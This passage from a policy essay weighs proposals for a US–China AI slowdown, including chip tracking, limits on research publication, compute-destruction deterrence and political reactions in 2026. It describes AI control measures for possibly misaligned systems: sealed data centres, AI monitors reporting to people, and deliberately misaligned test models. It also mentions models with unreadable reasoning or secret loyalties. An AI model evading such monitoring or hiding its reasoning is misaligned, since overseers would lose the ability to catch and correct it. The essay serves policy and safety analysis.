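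Scher and colleagues admit that under these measures countries would forgo useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they think tyranny is more likely on the present course, since one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence.

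Plan A is less restrictive. Existing companies would keep training and selling AI, and the two governments would raise the shared limit together. In the plan's scenario, the economy grows so fast that every American receives a yearly dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. This matters politically because voters who are getting rich have less reason to abandon the deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the growth figures are too optimistic but expects the plan to work even with much lower growth.

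A speed limit would require the smallest sacrifice. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

The country that is behind in AI gains most from a slowdown. Plan A's designers expect China to accept one because it is losing and would welcome an enforced tie. One critic doubts that China thinks it is losing, since American models are perhaps eight months ahead but China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that if China did catch up, it would be less interested in a deal but the United States would be more interested.

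In the two-country example, mutual restraint was worth 0.63 to each country before the alignment research, and even a country certain to win a race could expect only 0.50. After the research, winning was worth 0.80 and losing 0.32, so a country with more than about a 65% chance of winning would rather race than accept an equal deal, even one that neither side could break. Negotiators would have to offer that country better terms than its rival, or reach an agreement while both countries still saw racing as too dangerous.

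### Finding the chips

Both detailed plans start with the hardware. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips rather than rely on voluntary registration, because each superpower would assume the other was hiding some. Registering only new chips would not be enough, since the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

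The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. A secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves extremely fast.

Even 1.5% can be a lot of computing power. If a country owned ten million advanced chips, it could hide 150,000, enough at the earlier rate to complete a run of 10^26 operations every 19 days. The ten-year estimate therefore assumes that an intelligence explosion takes far more computing than a few large training runs, because researchers also need chips for experiments and for their AI assistants. The estimate would also be shorter if the secret project learned much better algorithms from the legitimate ones.

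### Who would solve alignment, and how long they would have

During MIRI's proposed halt, researchers could study existing models and train small new ones, with inspectors checking that medium-sized runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues considered having AI do most of the alignment research. They grant that this might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but call it "an irresponsible gamble" because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or might be misaligned, and stronger ones would be more dangerous. A drawback of the halt is that researchers couldn't test a method on systems stronger than today's until the restrictions eased.

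They would lift the restrictions once there was an alignment field with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project that the whole world could monitor. They write that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

Under Plan A, the two countries stop raising the limit in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and spend years using those systems for alignment research. At first, nobody assumes that the systems are trustworthy. They work in sealed data centres whose connections are too slow for anyone to copy a model out, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned models to see what they can do without being caught or stopped. Alexander concedes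 that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the countries don't build one yet.

Governments would give some AI systems the final say over a few dangerous powers around 2040, once they are confident that those systems are aligned. A president would still make policy, but an aligned system controlling the nuclear missiles would refuse an order to fire them during a coup. Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if the systems advise it.

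MIRI's Nate Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts that it would work. He expects that people and AI systems, working together, would settle on wrong answers about alignment and then press ahead. He thinks its best chance is that it might produce evidence alarming enough for leaders to switch to a full shutdown, which the scenario includes as Plan S.

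The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a shutdown mainly because it doubts that any deal would last. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after only a couple of years. Hiding a dangerous project also gets easier as chips and algorithms improve.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's authors individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and estimate that such a deal would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. At that rate, about 6.3% a year, a deal would have a 27% chance of lasting twenty years intact and a 14% chance of lasting thirty. A halt that needs decades must therefore be much more stable than Plan A. It might be, since countries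 that build fewer chips and fewer stronger models during a halt have less to gain by leaving.

### Publish the research or restrict it

Plan A and MIRI's draft differ most on research. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Plan A would require companies to publish nearly all of their research, including algorithms, code and experiments, while keeping the trained models secure.

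Plan A argues that publication would help rivals trust one another. Thousands of outsiders could search the records for forbidden work, and they would be harder to fool than a few tired auditors because a cheater would struggle to predict what they might notice. Publication should also weaken the race, because a company gains little from inventing an algorithm that its competitors can use the same day. Suppose a new design made a model slightly better but its reasoning impossible to read. A company that could keep the design secret would be tempted to use it, and would fear that others already were. If everyone had to publish, each company could see that the others were not using it.

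Safety research could speed up too, since academics and small nonprofits could run experiments on the newest models and criticise each company's safety case. Governments would no longer depend on advice from the companies they regulate. A company or government would find it hard to train a secret loyalty into a model if outsiders could inspect every step.

If research is published, secret projects can read it too. Plan A estimates, very roughly, that 67% of new algorithms would leak under full publication, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites that they couldn't leave.

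A critic in a discussion with the AI Futures Project proposes almost the opposite. Researchers would need security clearances, and sharing advanced AI knowledge with outsiders would be a serious crime. The United States and China would each place officials in the other's laboratories. The critic points out that Google's researchers freely published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success, and that American law has restricted publication about military radar since the Second World War. The critic sees the slower progress caused by secrecy as most of the benefit.

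One of the plan's authors answered that limits on what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases, though he was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared. Another participant asked what would happen if the cleared researchers found an algorithm efficient enough to run on hidden chips. Both governments would know it, and each could use it without the other finding out. The critic accepted that this would still probably be fatal and hoped only for delay.

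Secrecy would delay the most dangerous discoveries, but once someone made one, the two governments would have little to reassure them. Publication would reassure them earlier, but would lose much of its value if small projects could use what they read.

Whether to publish algorithmic progress depends mainly on how much of it small projects could use. A project with 1.5% of the world's chips has about a 67th of the total. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling about threefold a year, and every improvement worked equally well for small projects, then in under four years such a project could match what all the world's chips can do today. If only a tenth of the progress carried over, it would need about 38 years. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large computing power, which favors publication.

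Averages can mislead, though, because progress sometimes jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, nearly two years' progress at once. Researchers might also find a different approach that needs few chips. The small training runs behind some of Anthropic's recent models support this worry somewhat, but Anthropic used far more chips for experiments in developing them than any hidden project would have.

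Better algorithms would also weaken the limits on training runs, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research too. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the research restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, protect informants, and look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs. The small number of skilled people may help enforcement less if AI systems take over much of the research.

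### If the deal breaks down

Plan A lets countries build up enormous computing power while holding back their AI. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

He estimates that total computing power will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Cheaters could also use published algorithms that the agreement had banned.

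How much harm is done when a deal collapses into a faster race depends on what would have happened without the deal. If a race would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, a faster one adds little risk. If the risk was only 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented any intelligence explosion, signing a deal that later collapses could be much more dangerous than never signing one. One reply to Davidson is that speed matters less than how much people know about alignment when the explosion starts, and they would know more after some years of research.

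Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving an encrypted message from the other country. A country that caught its rival cheating could destroy or switch off the rival's computing power within hours, and the rival could do the same in return.

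Davidson doubts that leaders would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to fire first, but here the honest side would have to strike first and lose its own data centres, chip factories and much of its automated industry. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. Under Davidson's figures, it would have four chips for every seven American ones in 2040, but only one for every ten after the destruction, because each country would be left with older chips in storage. A Chinese leader might well prefer to race, and a few days' hesitation might be enough for the cheater to win.

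Another critic notes that radar can show a missile launch, while the evidence of a forbidden intelligence explosion might be the conflicting opinions of a panel of experts. A country might also pull the switch for reasons unrelated to AI if it thought its economy depended less on computing than its rival's.

Davidson suggests giving the decision to strike to highly reliable AI systems that would act without human approval. This would require the alignment that the slowdown is supposed to provide. He also suggests freezing the number of chips at first and raising capabilities slowly through better software. That leaves less room for a software intelligence explosion, and countries could add chips later, whereas they would not willingly demolish data centres they had already built. But better software leaks more easily than hardware, and the most efficient models may reason in ways people can't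 read. He is unsure which route is safer but leans towards starting with software.

A deterrent can also work without a treaty, which is its main attraction in the current political climate. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* summarises it, a country that seemed close to dominating others through AI, or to losing control of it, could expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking, using insiders or, in the extreme, bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff is already emerging and propose stabilising it with clear rules for escalation, data centres far from cities and more openness about what happens inside them. But sabotage only delays a rival and doesn't solve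 the problem of how to build AI safely. It also works badly if progress comes from algorithms that a rival can store on a disk.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

Inspectors can show that a company is training a model, but someone still has to decide whether the company should stop. In one episode of Plan A, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other, and eventually agree to a ban.

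The critic who doubted that China thinks it is losing objected that this is not a procedure. Countries sign agreements so that disputes don't come down to threats, and few would let a rival gain the power to destroy their economies without first knowing how the two would settle disagreements. A vote would be hard to design, because either superpower would object to a tiebreaker that might favor the other. The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to include and would adopt a better one if somebody proposed it. They considered even case-by-case bargaining an improvement over the present situation.

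MIRI's draft solves this only in part. Its executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, which keeps decisions quick but doesn't resolve a tie between them. The draft's fixed limits help more. If the limit is 10^24 operations, the two governments can disagree about whether a training run is dangerous and still agree that it is illegal. Plan A's changing limit on capabilities allows more useful AI, but the governments have to agree again at every step on what is dangerous.

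Another critic thinks the weakest part of Plan A is its reliance on officials to act on evidence. Instruments can record what a company did, but the people in charge can still explain away warning signs, even public ones. Publishing the evidence makes this harder because outsiders can respond, but the critic's objection applies to any slowdown that relies on judgment, including Amodei's tests before release. The countries could reduce the problem by writing down beforehand which test results require a stop, as an if-then commitment does, although they would then depend on the tests.

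The critic also worries about surveillance. Plan A would let inspectors see most of what AI systems do, so if most of the economy ran on AI, governments could read almost everything. The plan reserves some computing power for services that keep no records, but the critic sees nothing to stop the two governments from dropping that part. The project replies that in a race, governments and companies would have at least as much power to spy on people, with less public oversight.

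### How Washington and Beijing answered

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump told reporters in Ireland that guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were raising things that "won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He repeated that "whoever wins AI wins".

On 14 September Trump told a conference by telephone that the fears were "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. On social media he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. In the same post, quoted in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*, he called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about.

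David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told companies worried about their unreleased models to slow down on their own and stop pretending they needed permission. Vice President Vance was milder, saying that Americans should not be afraid of AI but that its risks deserved consideration.

China's foreign ministry didn't take up the idea of a slowdown. It called for open and inclusive development and warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could disrupt the global governance of AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*. The state-run newspaper Global Times was harsher, claiming that the proposal aimed to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto). Chinese experts in the same newspaper said that treating AI as a contest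 over national security turns safety into a geopolitical dispute.

Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks America is winning and the danger is exaggerated. Beijing objects to the proposed plan because it came from an American company whose chief executive also wants to keep advanced chips from China. Offering China equal terms might address Beijing's objection, but it would strengthen Trump's.

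The American and Chinese governments had an early chance to talk. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reports that Xi Jinping was due at the White House on 24 September, and that Trump said the two were "going to get along". On 29 September, Trump signed his accord with six American companies and no Chinese ones. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told the Los Angeles Times that a coordinated slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" as things stand.

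### How much time is left

Plan A's schedule was already tight when the project published it. In the story, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, the deal follows in 2029, and without it superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. In November 2026, the project moved its forecast earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

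Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare. If engineers began in December 2026, they would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Even if they finished early, there would be a roughly even chance that AI had passed the level at which Plan A's long pause begins, according to the project's own forecast. The forecast may be wrong, since its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company. But it would have to be wrong by a couple of years for a deal in 2029 to come in time.

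MIRI's draft is also becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, and warned that countries should stop before anyone trained AI that could automate much of AI research. After that point, limiting new training would not be enough, because people could use existing systems to find better algorithms. Governments would also have to control how people use those systems, which would require more intrusive inspections. By Anthropic's count, Claude leads a quarter of the company's AI research and development, so that point may be close.

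Some steps could start sooner. Scher and colleagues propose beginning with measures to build confidence and make projects more transparent, and governments could adopt Amodei's proposed ban on weapons work without inspecting any chips. These steps would build habits of cooperation but gain little time. Stopping the largest research clusters outright would gain more, and inspectors could check compliance with satellites and site visits, because it is much easier to tell that a data centre is idle than that its work stays within a limit on capabilities. In Plan A's scenario, the countries halt large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029 before they build more precise controls.

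Governments could use such a halt to install the monitoring equipment while researchers studied existing models. If the researchers would need two years on average to find a workable alignment method, an eighteen-month halt would give them about a 53% chance of finding one before it ended. If they would need ten years on average, the chance would be 14%. In that case the equipment would matter more, because it could make a longer slowdown possible.
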